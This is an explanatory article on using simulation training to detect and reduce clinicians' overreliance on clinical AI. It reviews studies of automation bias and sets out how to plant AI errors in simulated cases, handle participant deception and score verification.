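# Simulation training against overreliance on clinical AI: handoffs, emergency surges and night shifts

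## Overreliance on clinical AI and why simulation is used against it

Overreliance on clinical AI means accepting wrong output from an AI system, or failing to look for a problem because the system did not report one. Hospitals use AI to draft notes, warn of patients who are getting worse and mark suspicious areas on scans, and they mostly rely on staff to check the output before anyone acts on it. Simulation training is one proposed way to make that check more dependable. Instructors give staff a realistic invented case, make the AI fail in it, watch whether anyone notices, and review what happened afterwards.

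A patient in England received a diagnosis of demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis and some other conditions, although the test result had read "null demyelination". An AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and writes it up, had left out "null". Whoever was responsible for the note let it through, but how closely they read it is unknown. The case appears in The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, an August 2026 report on a warning from the patient watchdog Healthwatch England. Such a note looks normal, so a busy clinician who only glances at it can miss the error.

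*What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), by the watchdog Healthwatch England, draws on a poll of 4,039 adults and 44 stories that people chose to send in. In one story, a healthcare professional found a wrong diagnosis in the summary of their own appointment. The stories show that such errors reach patients, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Healthwatch England accepts that scribes may make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians writing their own notes.

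Wrong AI output can also reach the record without overreliance. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his twenties whose London GP practice filed an AI summary that wrongly said he had type 2 diabetes and probable angina. He had been to hospital with tonsillitis. According to an NHS representative, the staff member reviewing the summary noticed the mistake and started to correct it, but got distracted and saved the original version. Because the reviewer had already caught the error, more practice at checking would probably not have prevented this. A nurse later questioned the diagnosis, and the patient said he was not diabetic.

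### Bias, complacency and two kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. For example, an emergency doctor might ask a chatbot for the likely causes of a patient's breathlessness before examining her, and then examine her only for those causes. Complacency is checking an automated system less than the task requires, as when a ward nurse with eight patients stops looking in on the ones whose computed risk score is low.

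Researchers long studied automation complacency and automation bias separately. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, treats them as overlapping, with attention central to both. Complacency appears when a person is doing several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Most hospital shifts fit this description fairly well.

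A commission error is following a wrong AI recommendation. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers went through 20 brain scans twice, once with software that marked suspected aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall that can burst) and once without it. Some of the marks were on harmless quirks of anatomy. On scans with these false marks, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with the software and 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way.

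An omission error occurs when a clinician misses a problem because the AI did not flag it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten NHS breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also fixated less often and gazed for less time on those cases when they used the AI. The exact figures deserve little weight, given the ten readers and a set of examinations deliberately rich in AI errors, but the comparison is fair because the same people read the same cases both ways.

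### How a wrong recommendation gets through

Suppose an AI system recommends co-amoxiclav, a penicillin-type antibiotic, for a patient whose record lists a severe reaction to penicillin, and a doctor prescribes it. This could have happened in three ways, and the prescription would look the same in each.

The clinician may have checked too little and never opened the allergy record. She may have opened it and skimmed the page without taking in the relevant line, so that five minutes later she could not have said what it listed. Or she may have read and understood the line but discounted it because she thought the entry was old or the system must already have allowed for it. Psychologists have distinguished between these explanations in laboratory experiments with people who were not clinicians.

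Clinical studies rarely separate too little checking from discounting, though some offer hints. The shorter gazes in the breast-screening experiment suggest too little checking. Discounting is consistent with another experiment in Sánchez's review, in which researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice but labeled it as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. Part of the apparent problem with AI may therefore be an older problem with how doctors weigh advice when they are unsure.

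Doctors who over-rely on clinical AI need different training depending on how they miss the evidence against a recommendation. A reminder to open the allergy record helps a doctor who would otherwise have skipped it, but not one who opens it and sees only what she expected. A doctor who notices the evidence but reasons it away needs to practice stopping when the record conflicts with the recommendation.

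A long run of correct outputs makes overreliance worse, partly because most checks find nothing wrong. If a tool is wrong 2 times in 100 and each check takes two minutes, a clinician will spend an average of 100 minutes per error found, even if checking catches every error, and 49 out of 50 checks will find that the AI was right. In general, the average time needed to find an error is *t*/*p*, where *t* is the time per check and *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong. As the tool improves, *p* shrinks and this time increases, while the harm from the rare error stays the same. Each check that finds no error makes checking seem a little less necessary, even to staff who never do this calculation.

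When AI models rarely err, clinicians grow less watchful and miss the few errors that do occur, which the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls a vigilance decrement. AHRQ also notes that hospitals often bring in AI to reduce staff workload, but clinicians who check every output thoroughly lose much of the time saved. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports complacency in both novices and experts and concludes that simple practice cannot overcome it.

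### The mammography experiment

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured commission errors among radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of breast-imaging findings that helps decide what happens to the patient next. Beside each image, they saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

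| Readers | Number | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, inexperienced readers got between two and three of the 12 misleading mammograms right, and very experienced readers got between five and six. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which publishes the journal. When the false suggestion was a category higher than the true one, inexperienced readers moved towards it significantly more than either of the other groups. Experience therefore gave only partial protection. Average reading time per mammogram also fell during the experiment, which either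 growing trust or familiarity with the interface could explain.

The experiment's design limits how far these percentages can be generalized. Dratsch and colleagues chose the suggestions themselves instead of using an AI, so the study measures how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from one. The readings had no consequences for any patient, and the very experienced group had five members. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the study doesn't show how the same radiologists would have rated the same 12 mammograms unaided. The 60-point gap among inexperienced readers is the difference between their results with good advice and with bad advice, and the good advice may well have raised the higher figure.

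The system's error rate was 12 in 40, or 30%, which Sánchez notes is far above that of systems in clinical use. The experiment therefore overstates the number of errors per hundred patients. It could overstate or understate the chance that a reader follows any given error, because frequent errors give readers many more opportunities to become suspicious than rare ones do. Readers were vulnerable despite these opportunities, but the size of the effect in routine screening remains unknown.

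### Where staff now meet AI

Handoff is the transfer of information about a patient, and responsibility for that patient, from one clinician or team to another. The AI output used at handoff is most often text. NHS organisations have instructions to set up AI scribes "at pace". Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026) records that in January 2026 NHS England published a register of the first 19 suppliers, which had self-certified that they met its core requirements. By August, The Next Web had counted 27 scribes in use in England.

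Figures on the use of AI scribes come mainly from general practice. *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of 1,003 UK GPs in August 2025, found that 14% were using a scribe at the time. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* reports that about 40% say they have used one. Of the survey's 141 current users, 45 saw errors often or always, though most errors were minor and more than half of the users thought the notes were better than their usual ones.

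*AI-Generated Clinical Summaries* compared AI summaries with transcripts of the consultations and found that omissions were the most common fault. Omissions are also harder to catch than incorrect statements. The doctor who ran the consultation can at least remember what the patient mentioned, but a colleague who receives the summary at a change of shift cannot. Healthwatch England expects AI scribes to move on to drafting hospital discharge letters, which are nearly always read by someone who was not present.

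The most common form of clinical AI in emergency departments and on wards is an alert. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, needs fast treatment, and software screens patient records for early signs day and night. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes two arrangements that keep people involved. Sepsis Watch routes the model's warnings to a nurse on a rapid response team. Telesepsis combined automated monitoring with nurse navigators and remote consultations in five emergency departments, where compliance with a US set of timed treatment steps rose from 68.4% to 78.3%. The comparison does not separate the effect of the software from that of the extra nurses.

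Alerts can also be very inaccurate. Hundreds of US hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had independently evaluated it. Sánchez recounts that when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. No clinician could have seen either rate from a single bedside. Staff learn to ignore a tool that gives so many false alarms, which Nguyen and colleagues discuss as alert fatigue, but they may still be reassured when it gives no alert for another patient.

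Similarly, imaging software moves urgent scans up the queue. In a trial included in Sánchez's review, four stroke centres started clot removal about 11 minutes sooner when they used automated detection of blocked brain arteries combined with group messaging.

The remaining tool is the chatbot, which a junior doctor is likely to use at night, when there are few seniors to ask. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians worked through written cases with a chatbot's suggestions available. Those given sound suggestions averaged 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, while those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of six cases averaged 73.3%.

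Research on clinical AI has not very closely matched where it is being adopted. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) gathered 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. Of these, 88 concerned diagnostic interpretation and 20 concerned screening or triage. Only 11 dealt with documentation and administration, the area where the NHS is adopting AI fastest.

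### What a simulation consists of, and its two uses

Simulation in healthcare means acting out a clinical case with no real patient at risk. It starts with a briefing, in which an instructor sets the scene, shows participants the equipment and tells them what they may do. If the case involves an AI tool, the instructor introduces it during the briefing, ideally in the terms staff would hear at work. The patient may be a mannequin, a life-size computerised dummy with a pulse and breath sounds. An operator changes its vital signs from another room. An actor can instead play the patient, a relative or the colleague handing over. Many AI cases use neither a mannequin nor an actor and run on a screen, with a patient record to search and the AI's output beside it.

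After the simulation, participants review what they did and why in a structured discussion called a debriefing. Instructors generally think most of the learning happens here, because people seldom notice their own omissions while they are busy.

The teaching exercise in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* shows that a screen-based simulation can be simple. Second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then opened a web application with a patient case and a chatbot. They ranked their possible diagnoses before they could consult the chatbot and again afterwards, so that comparing the two lists would show how it had affected their thinking.

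Simulation suits this problem because AI errors on a real ward are rare, can't be scheduled and often go unrecognised at the time. No ethics committee would let researchers leave a known error uncorrected to see who catches it before it reaches a patient. In a simulated case, the designer knows the right answer, chooses when the AI fails and can give 30 people the same failure, as a group at Imperial College London did with doctors in a simulated intensive-care room. Simulation also records what people do. Of the 57 studies in Strong and colleagues' collection that measured trust in AI, 41 relied mainly on asking people about it, but what a doctor reports about her trust may differ from what she does with an allergy record on a night shift.

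Simulation can be used to measure behaviour or to change it, and the two uses need different designs. To measure behaviour, the organiser keeps the planted error secret, gives everyone the same case, and compares participants who received wrong AI output with those who received correct output or none. To show that training changed behaviour, the organiser trains only one of two groups and then gives both a new case. Repeating the old case would not work, because participants who have just learned that the AI was rigged will look for the next mistake.

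The chatbot trial illustrates the difference. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, and the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. As Sánchez points out, the trial shows that the course did not make these physicians immune to overreliance, but not whether they would have done worse without it.

A simulation has to count how often staff reject good AI advice, as well as how often they follow bad advice, because the goal is not simply to make them suspicious. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, also in Sánchez's review, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Training that led radiologists to dismiss every prompt would lose those benefits.

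Reviews of automation bias in medicine often recommend simulation with deliberately wrong AI advice. The recommendation is sensible, but it isn't evidence that the training works, and there are serious reasons to doubt that it will. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded in 2010 that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, regard human vigilance as an unreliable safeguard and look to the design of the tools to support it. Training that only reduced the bias would still help a ward, though, if it led staff to catch some of the errors they now miss.

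## How an AI error is built into a simulated case

A planted error is a deliberate mistake in the AI output that participants see in a simulated case. The case designer chooses what kind of mistake the AI makes, how believable it looks and what else in the room could expose it. The designer also chooses how often the AI is right and what participants are told about the AI beforehand. All of these choices affect how participants behave, so a claim that doctors caught 83% of the errors is hard to interpret without knowing what the errors were.

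### The Imperial College intensive-care simulation

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 intensive-care doctors to treat six simulated patients with sepsis. They wanted to measure how doctors respond to bad advice, not to train them, but a teaching hospital could copy most of their method.

The room held a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a handover note, and an experimenter played the bedside nurse. After assessing the patient, the doctor chose how much intravenous fluid and noradrenaline (a vasopressor, which raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels) to give over the next hour. She also rated her confidence and said whether she wanted a senior colleague's opinion. A large screen then showed the doses that an AI system supposedly recommended, and she answered the same questions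 again. Finally, she said whether she would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. Her answer showed whether she thought the doses were dangerous, not just whether she disagreed with them.

The researchers wrote every recommendation themselves instead of using an AI system. Each doctor saw six recommendations, two of which the researchers had made unsafe by setting the dose of fluid, noradrenaline or both far too high or too low. One unsafe recommendation was a sharp increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves. The drug would have narrowed her blood vessels, making it harder for her heart to pump blood forward and forcing more of it back through the leaks.

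Altogether, the doctors saw 152 safe and 76 unsafe recommendations. The gaze figures come from the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses worked. A fixation is a moment when the eyes rest on one spot.

| | After safe advice | After unsafe advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor would stop the recommendation | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor asked for senior help | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in fluid dose (ml/h) | 80 | 40 |
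| Average change in vasopressor dose (mcg/kg/min) | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Average fixations on the AI screen | 700 | 960 |

Doctors stopped most of the unsafe recommendations, but also more than a quarter of the safe ones. Some refusals of safe recommendations may have been reasonable, because nobody knows the best dose for a particular sepsis patient, and the doctors' own first choices varied widely. The overall figure of 83% is probably slightly too high, because Festor and colleagues give 79% for junior doctors and 83% for seniors, which should put it at around 82%. The difference is about one recommendation in 76.

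The paper's abstract reports a more favorable result, that clinicians rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. The 92% includes cases in which the doctor did not stop the unsafe recommendation but asked for senior help, which Festor and colleagues think would most likely have led to its rejection. But no senior doctor took part in those decisions, and the senior doctors in the experiment failed to stop about 17% of unsafe recommendations. A request for help also doesn't show that the doctor had noticed anything wrong, since doctors had asked for help in 40% of cases before they saw any recommendation.

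The 29% for safe advice excludes requests for help, which doctors made after 36% of safe recommendations. Counting both groups the same way would put the safe figure between 36% and 65%. A fairer summary is that doctors stopped about four in five unsafe recommendations themselves and took no protective step in about one in twelve.

A doctor who stops a recommendation may still have let it affect her own prescription. Festor and colleagues measured this influence as

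influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

so that 0 means the doctor ignored the advice and 1 means she adopted it. A doctor who first chose 0.10, saw a recommendation of 0.50 and settled on 0.20 would score 0.25. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. A doctor could therefore call the recommended dose dangerous and still move part of the way towards it. The doctors whom unsafe advice influenced most did tend to ask for senior help, which might have limited the damage.

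In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to argue against whatever the doctor had decided. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, changed their minds and accepted an unsafe recommendation they had first stopped. Festor and colleagues suggest that a short briefing on the points the nurse raised (the technology's benefits, its limits and the legal position) could have prevented this, but they did not test such a briefing. Two doctors are too few to estimate how often a colleague's opinion would change a doctor's decision on a ward. Still, a colleague who sides with the AI is a realistic source of pressure that instructors can easily add to a case.

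*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that the extra attention doctors gave to unsafe advice went almost entirely to the recommended doses, not to the AI's explanations of them. The doctors did not look more at the chart, the monitor or the patient than they did after safe advice, although they could have found evidence there of why the dose was wrong. This is weaker evidence of poor checking than it sounds, because they had examined the same patient a few minutes earlier and may have remembered what they needed.

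The conditions also favoured the doctors. They had no time pressure and saw only one patient at a time. They made one decision per patient, so they never had to reconsider as a patient got worse on the wrong dose. No other work competed for their attention, which made complacency less likely. They also chose a dose before seeing the AI's, a safeguard that a busy doctor using a real tool could easily skip.

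Doctors failed to stop 17% of the unsafe advice in a quiet room where a third of the recommendations were unsafe, and extremely so. They may miss a much larger share when they meet one subtle error in a hundred while looking after a full ward. A hospital therefore can't reliably estimate a tool's overall safety by multiplying its error rate by 17%. For a sepsis tool that gives unsafe advice 1 time in 100, multiplying the two gives 0.17%, but the share of recommendations that are unsafe and not stopped could be much higher.

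### Wrong, silent or unavailable

An AI system can fail by giving wrong output, by missing a problem or by being unavailable. In a simulated sepsis case, the software might recommend a dangerous dose, raise no alert for a patient who is getting worse, or show an offline message. A wrong dose tests for commission errors and a missing alert for omission errors. An offline message mainly tests whether staff can work without the software, which is useful to know but is a weak test of overreliance.

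In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared an aid that gives wrong advice with one that gives no advice. In this non-clinical experiment, participants ran a simulated process-control system and diagnosed its faults. One group never had an aid. The others had an aid that was right for several trials in a row and then unexpectedly either gave a wrong diagnosis or disappeared.

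When the aid worked, people diagnosed problems faster, more accurately and with less effort. They lost some of these gains when the aid gave a wrong answer or became unavailable, but accuracy fell much further when the answer was wrong. People who lost the aid took longer and became only modestly less accurate, plausibly because having no answer led them to work the problem out, whereas those given a wrong answer could simply accept it.

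In *Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support*, Lyell, Lustig and colleagues asked 34 medical students at Macquarie University in Australia to diagnose nine patients from a short history and a chest X-ray. For three patients, the students also saw correct findings that supposedly came from an AI. For another three, the findings were wrong, and for the remaining three, they saw a message that decision support was unavailable. The students' diagnoses were right 81% of the time with correct findings, 60% with none and 49% with wrong ones.

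The students therefore did worse with a wrong AI than with no AI. The gap of 11 percentage points is based on about 100 diagnoses in each condition, and Lyell and colleagues report no significance test, so chance could account for some of it. Still, the two experiments together suggest that a hospital with time to simulate only one kind of failure should simulate wrong output rather than an outage.

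Problems that the AI misses are harder to build into a case. In Wickens and colleagues' experiment the aid disappeared, and someone waiting for a diagnosis can presumably see that none has arrived. A missing sepsis alert is harder to notice, because the nurse sees exactly what she would see if the patient were well. These cases also take longer to run, because the instructor has to give participants enough other work that they might plausibly not look for the problem themselves.

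Training with one kind of failure doesn't prepare people for another. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 24 participants learned to run a process-control simulation with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced missed alarms during training, while the others were only told that failures might occur. The first group later checked the alarms more and made fewer omission errors, but checked the system's diagnoses no more carefully and made as many commission errors as the others. The groups were small enough that a modest benefit could have gone undetected, but this evidence gives no reason to expect that practising with missed sepsis alerts will make staff better at questioning a wrong dose.

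Designers of alert-based cases also have to choose between false alarms and misses. Wickens and colleagues note that earlier research on alerting systems had found false alarms more troublesome than misses. However, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a Flinders University thesis, found no evidence of this in simulated baggage screening with an aid that was right 95% of the time. A hospital is probably better off planting the error its own software makes more often, or the one that would harm its patients more.

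### An error that someone could catch

A planted error has to be believable. If the AI recommends a hundred times the usual dose, nearly everyone will refuse, and the instructor will learn only that staff can spot an obvious error. Festor and colleagues accept that their extreme doses may have made doctors look better at stopping bad advice than they are. Nagendran and colleagues describe the choice of extreme doses as deliberate, because it gives a lower limit on how often doctors follow dangerous advice. By this reasoning, doctors who accepted about one in six extreme doses would accept a larger share of borderline ones.

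But large errors are not always easy to catch. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* describes an experiment in which people used AI predictions to judge which remotely monitored patients would need urgent care. Their decisions were much worse when the prediction was most wrong, even though they also had data that did not support it. The doctors at Imperial may have done better because they had already chosen a dose themselves, or because they had more expertise. Designers should therefore test a simulated error on people rather than assume it is obvious because it is large.

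Lyell and colleagues wanted errors that a student might believe. The incorrect AI output marked plausible findings that were not on the X-ray and left out the findings that pointed to the true diagnosis. A student who accepted it would miss the real problem and might also treat one the patient didn't have.

An error also has to be detectable for participants to learn from it. The designer should be able to name the evidence that exposes each error and confirm that participants can get to it. If the AI recommends co-amoxiclav to a patient with a penicillin allergy, participants need to be able to open the allergy page in the simulated record. If an AI scribe changes "null demyelination" to "demyelination", the doctor who receives the note needs the original test report. Without it, she has no way to check the note, so accepting it is not overreliance.

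The evidence must also be independent of the AI. Hospital software often copies text between documents, and a careless designer might let the planted diagnosis appear in the summary, the problem list and the referral letter. A careful doctor who checked all three would find the error confirmed each time. This happens in real records, so it could make a good advanced case, but only if at least one source remains free of the error, such as the laboratory report or the patient.

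Participants also need enough knowledge to recognise the evidence when they see it. The simplest way to test this is to give the case to similar people without the AI. In the Macquarie experiment, students got 51% of diagnoses wrong when the AI was wrong, but they got 40% wrong with no AI. Only the 11-point difference can reflect the bad advice, and the rest is the ordinary difficulty of reading chest X-rays. A case that hardly anyone can solve unaided can't be used to test whether participants check the AI, and staff who fail it need teaching in the subject, such as radiology, before they practise with AI.

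The correct answer to each case also needs checking. Lyell and colleagues argue that clinical experts must help design both the scenarios and the gold standard, the answers against which researchers mark participants. In their study, a qualified radiologist validated the scenarios and diagnoses. The Imperial team tried its cases on intensive-care doctors outside the study, who agreed with 93% of the "safe" and "unsafe" labels.

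That is a high level of agreement, but the reviewing doctors belonged to the college's own critical-care research group. In the experiment, participants said they would stop 29% of the recommendations labelled safe. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gap suggests that close colleagues may agree with each other more than with the doctors who later work through the case. A hospital would benefit from including at least one outside reviewer. Where reviewers disagree, the designer can accept a range of doses or drop the case. If the case keeps a single contested answer, an instructor may correct a doctor who was right.

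Reviewers should read the correct AI outputs as carefully as the wrong ones. If a supposedly correct summary leaves out a drug by accident, a participant who spots the omission will appear to be rejecting good advice.

Realism matters less than these checks. According to Lyell and colleagues, a simulation needs to reproduce only the essentials of a decision, if participants have the information and tools they would expect at work. For X-rays, this meant telling students why the patient had come in and giving them a viewer that could zoom and adjust the image. An error that can be seen only by zooming in is fair if the zoom works. The whole experiment ran on a website, without a mannequin.

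### How often the AI is right, and what staff hear about it

Designers put some correct outputs before the error, because someone who meets an error in the first case has had no reason yet to rely on the AI. The Imperial doctors always began with one safe recommendation, and the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions. On a ward, a clinician might see hundreds of correct outputs before a bad one. A short run is easier to schedule, but it probably makes staff look more watchful than they would be after months with a reliable tool.

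Only the first error comes as a surprise. A doctor who has just stopped a dangerous dose may well check later recommendations more closely. Wickens and colleagues built their comparison around the first failure, whereas the main Imperial figures combine each doctor's first and second unsafe recommendations. The Imperial team varied the order of the cases, so any extra caution didn't always affect the same case, but it is still included in the average. A hospital that wants to know how staff respond to an unexpected error should report the first one separately.

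The error rate is the hardest part to make realistic. A third of the recommendations at Imperial were unsafe, and half of the AI findings at Macquarie were wrong. Both teams had a practical reason for these high rates. If an AI errs 1 time in 100 and each case takes the seven minutes the Imperial team estimated, a doctor would need almost 12 hours to meet one error. Trainers can instead plant one error per person in a short session and recruit more people, or spread cases over several months of ordinary training days so that participants don't know which session contains the error.

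Frequent errors can teach staff to distrust the AI altogether. Slides from the US National Academies describe the "cry wolf" effect, in which people trust an automated system less than they should and end up ignoring it or switching it off. Instructors can mistake this distrust for success if they count only the unsafe recommendations that staff reject. The Imperial doctors could have scored perfectly on that count by refusing every recommendation, but they would have rejected all 152 safe ones along with the 76 unsafe ones. Instructors need enough correct outputs in the session to notice this problem. They can measure it with signal detection methods, which distinguish a general readiness to reject advice from the ability to tell good advice from bad.

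The same slides distinguish trust, an attitude, from dependence, a behaviour, and note that the two are often only weakly correlated. People will use automation they distrust if their workload is high or their employer requires it. A nurse who leaves a session full of AI errors saying she will never trust the sepsis score again may therefore still rely on it during her next busy shift. The training would then have lowered her opinion of the tool without improving how she checks it.

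What participants hear beforehand also matters, but a general warning evidently does not remove the problem. The Imperial team told doctors that the AI had performed well on past patients' data but that nobody had yet tested it on new patients. Lyell and colleagues gave a stronger warning, telling students that the AI had occasionally been wrong and that they should always double-check its advice. The students still did worse with wrong findings than with none. Because there was no unwarned group, we cannot tell whether the warning helped.

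Telling participants that one of today's six recommendations is wrong would spoil the exercise, because they would compare all six to find the odd one out, which they could never do at work. Saying nothing is also unrealistic, because hospitals usually tell staff that AI output needs checking. It is sensible to give participants the same warning that staff would hear when they first get the real tool. An instructor who is teaching rather than measuring performance has more freedom, and might show one error openly, let everyone find the evidence against it, and then hide the next one.

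### Deceiving participants and telling them afterwards

The Imperial and Macquarie experiments both deceived their participants. Doctors and students believed they were seeing the output of an AI system, but researchers had written it. Imperial College London's public registration of its study, *Impact and Safety of AI in Decision Making in the ICU*, states that the investigators would deliberately insert unsafe suggestions to see whether doctors detected them. Ethics reviewers approved both studies.

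The case for deception is that announcing the error would change what the exercise measures, and that no patient can be harmed in a simulation. The main objection concerns consent. The Imperial doctors volunteered, signed a consent form and were paid, but none of this applies to a nurse on a compulsory training day, whose manager may also be in the room. If she misses the planted error in front of colleagues, she may reasonably feel that her employer set a trap for her.

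Instructors can answer much of this objection without revealing the error. They can tell everyone at the start that the simulated AI, like any real one, may be wrong, and that they will explain some details of the exercise only at the end. They can also keep individual results out of appraisals and promise this in advance. Participants who agree on these terms know that the exercise may mislead them, though not how. Knowing this makes them slightly more alert than they would be at work, which is a minor drawback for training but a reason to treat any measurement of overreliance as a low estimate.

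Instructors then have to decide when to reveal the error. If they reveal it right after the case, participants still remember what they looked at and why, but they will approach every later case with suspicion. Waiting until the end of the session keeps the later cases useful. Waiting until the last member of staff has taken part is the best way to keep the error secret, since colleagues talk, but it could leave people with false beliefs for weeks. A student who accepted one of the invented X-ray findings at Macquarie might go on thinking she had seen a real example. For training, the end of the session is the latest defensible time, because participants may be treating patients the next morning.

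At the end of the study, the Imperial team told all its doctors that the recommendations were synthetic, so that the experience would not colour their view of real AI systems. Participants in training also need to know which outputs were wrong, which were right and where the evidence was. If the hospital uses a real tool of the same kind, they need to know that the simulated error rate was not that tool's rate. If an actor argued for the AI, the instructor should say that the arguments were scripted, because otherwise junior doctors may trust nurses who question them a little less.

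## How checking is measured

A case with a good planted error still needs a way to score what participants do. The final decision is the easiest thing to score, because the instructor can see at once whether a doctor accepted the wrong dose, but it doesn't show how thoroughly the doctor checked. An instructor who looked only at decisions would praise a doctor who was right without checking anything, and would recommend more careful checking to a doctor who had opened every relevant page and still made the wrong decision.

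Both happened often in an experiment on prescribing. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe for invented patients on a simulated electronic system. Each patient's list included one drug that was dangerous for them, and a built-in drug reference explained why. In some scenarios, the software gave a correct alert about the dangerous drug. In others, it gave no alert about that drug and a false alarm about a safe one. In the rest, the students had no alerts.

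When the alerts were wrong, students avoided the dangerous drug in only 55 of 240 scenarios. In 35 of those 55, they had never opened the drug's page in the reference. Some probably knew the drug already and others may have guessed, so these 35 don't count as successful checks. Students opened the page in 37 scenarios but still prescribed the drug in 17 of them.

A final score also may not show whether someone saw the AI's advice. In the trial that gave 44 physicians optional access to a chatbot, only about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. So the average for the group offered flawed suggestions probably includes scores from some physicians who never read one.

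### The verification score

The verification score is the share of the items needed to test an AI output that a person looked at before acting:

verification score = relevant items opened before acting / items needed to test the output

Suppose an AI system recommends 80 mg of enoxaparin, a blood thinner, twice a day for a woman with a clot in her lung. A doctor needs three facts to check this dose: the patient's weight, because the dose depends on it; her kidney function, because the kidneys clear the drug; and her current drugs, because a second blood thinner could cause serious bleeding. The record shows a weight of 80 kg, very poor kidney function and no other blood thinner. The dose fits her weight, but with kidneys this poor she should get it once a day.

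A doctor who opens the weight and the drug list and then prescribes the recommended dose scores 2/3, or 0.67, and makes a commission error. A colleague who opens only the kidney result scores 0.33 and catches the mistake. She may have known where errors with this drug usually occur or just been lucky. If the AI had used the wrong weight instead, she would have missed the error. The score measures how thoroughly someone checked the output, so instructors need to report both the score and the decision.

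The designer should list the necessary items before anyone takes part, or they may be tempted to add whatever the successful participants happened to open. Reading a patient's weight on the AI's own screen doesn't count as checking it, because the AI may have copied it wrongly. Someone who clicks through all 40 pages of the record will score a perfect 1, so the designer should also record how many irrelevant pages people open. With three items, the score can take only four values, which is too coarse to rank individuals on one case. Laboratory studies of training have used the score mainly to compare groups.

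### Less checking and more prescribing errors

The prescribing experiment in effect measured verification only by whether the student opened the reference page for the dangerous drug. Each column below covers 240 scenarios.

| | Correct alerts | No alerts | Wrong alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opened the page for the dangerous drug | 44.2% | 47.1% | 15.4% |
| Prescribed the dangerous drug | 8.3% | 47.1% | 77.1% |
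| Prescribed it after opening the page | 7.5% | 35.4% | 45.9% |
| Prescribed it without opening the page | 9.0% | 57.5% | 82.8% |

The researchers had told the students that alerts could be wrong and that they should believe the reference if the two disagreed. Even so, students with wrong alerts opened the crucial page about a third as often as students with none.

The students still did some checking. In 48.9% of the scenarios with a false alarm, they opened the reference page for the safe drug that had triggered it. The alerts seem to have changed where students looked as well as how much. An instructor who counted any use of the reference as checking would have missed this, which is a good reason to count only the relevant items.

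Students also made fewer commission errors when they had opened the right page. They wrongly left out the safe drug in 82.8% of cases when they had not opened its page, and in 45.9% when they had.

Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that reduced checking caused the prescribing errors. The researchers controlled which alerts appeared, so the effect of the alerts on checking is well supported. But the students chose whether to open a page, and those who already suspected a drug may have been more likely both to look it up and to avoid it. Making every student open the page would therefore probably not cut errors from 83% to 46%.

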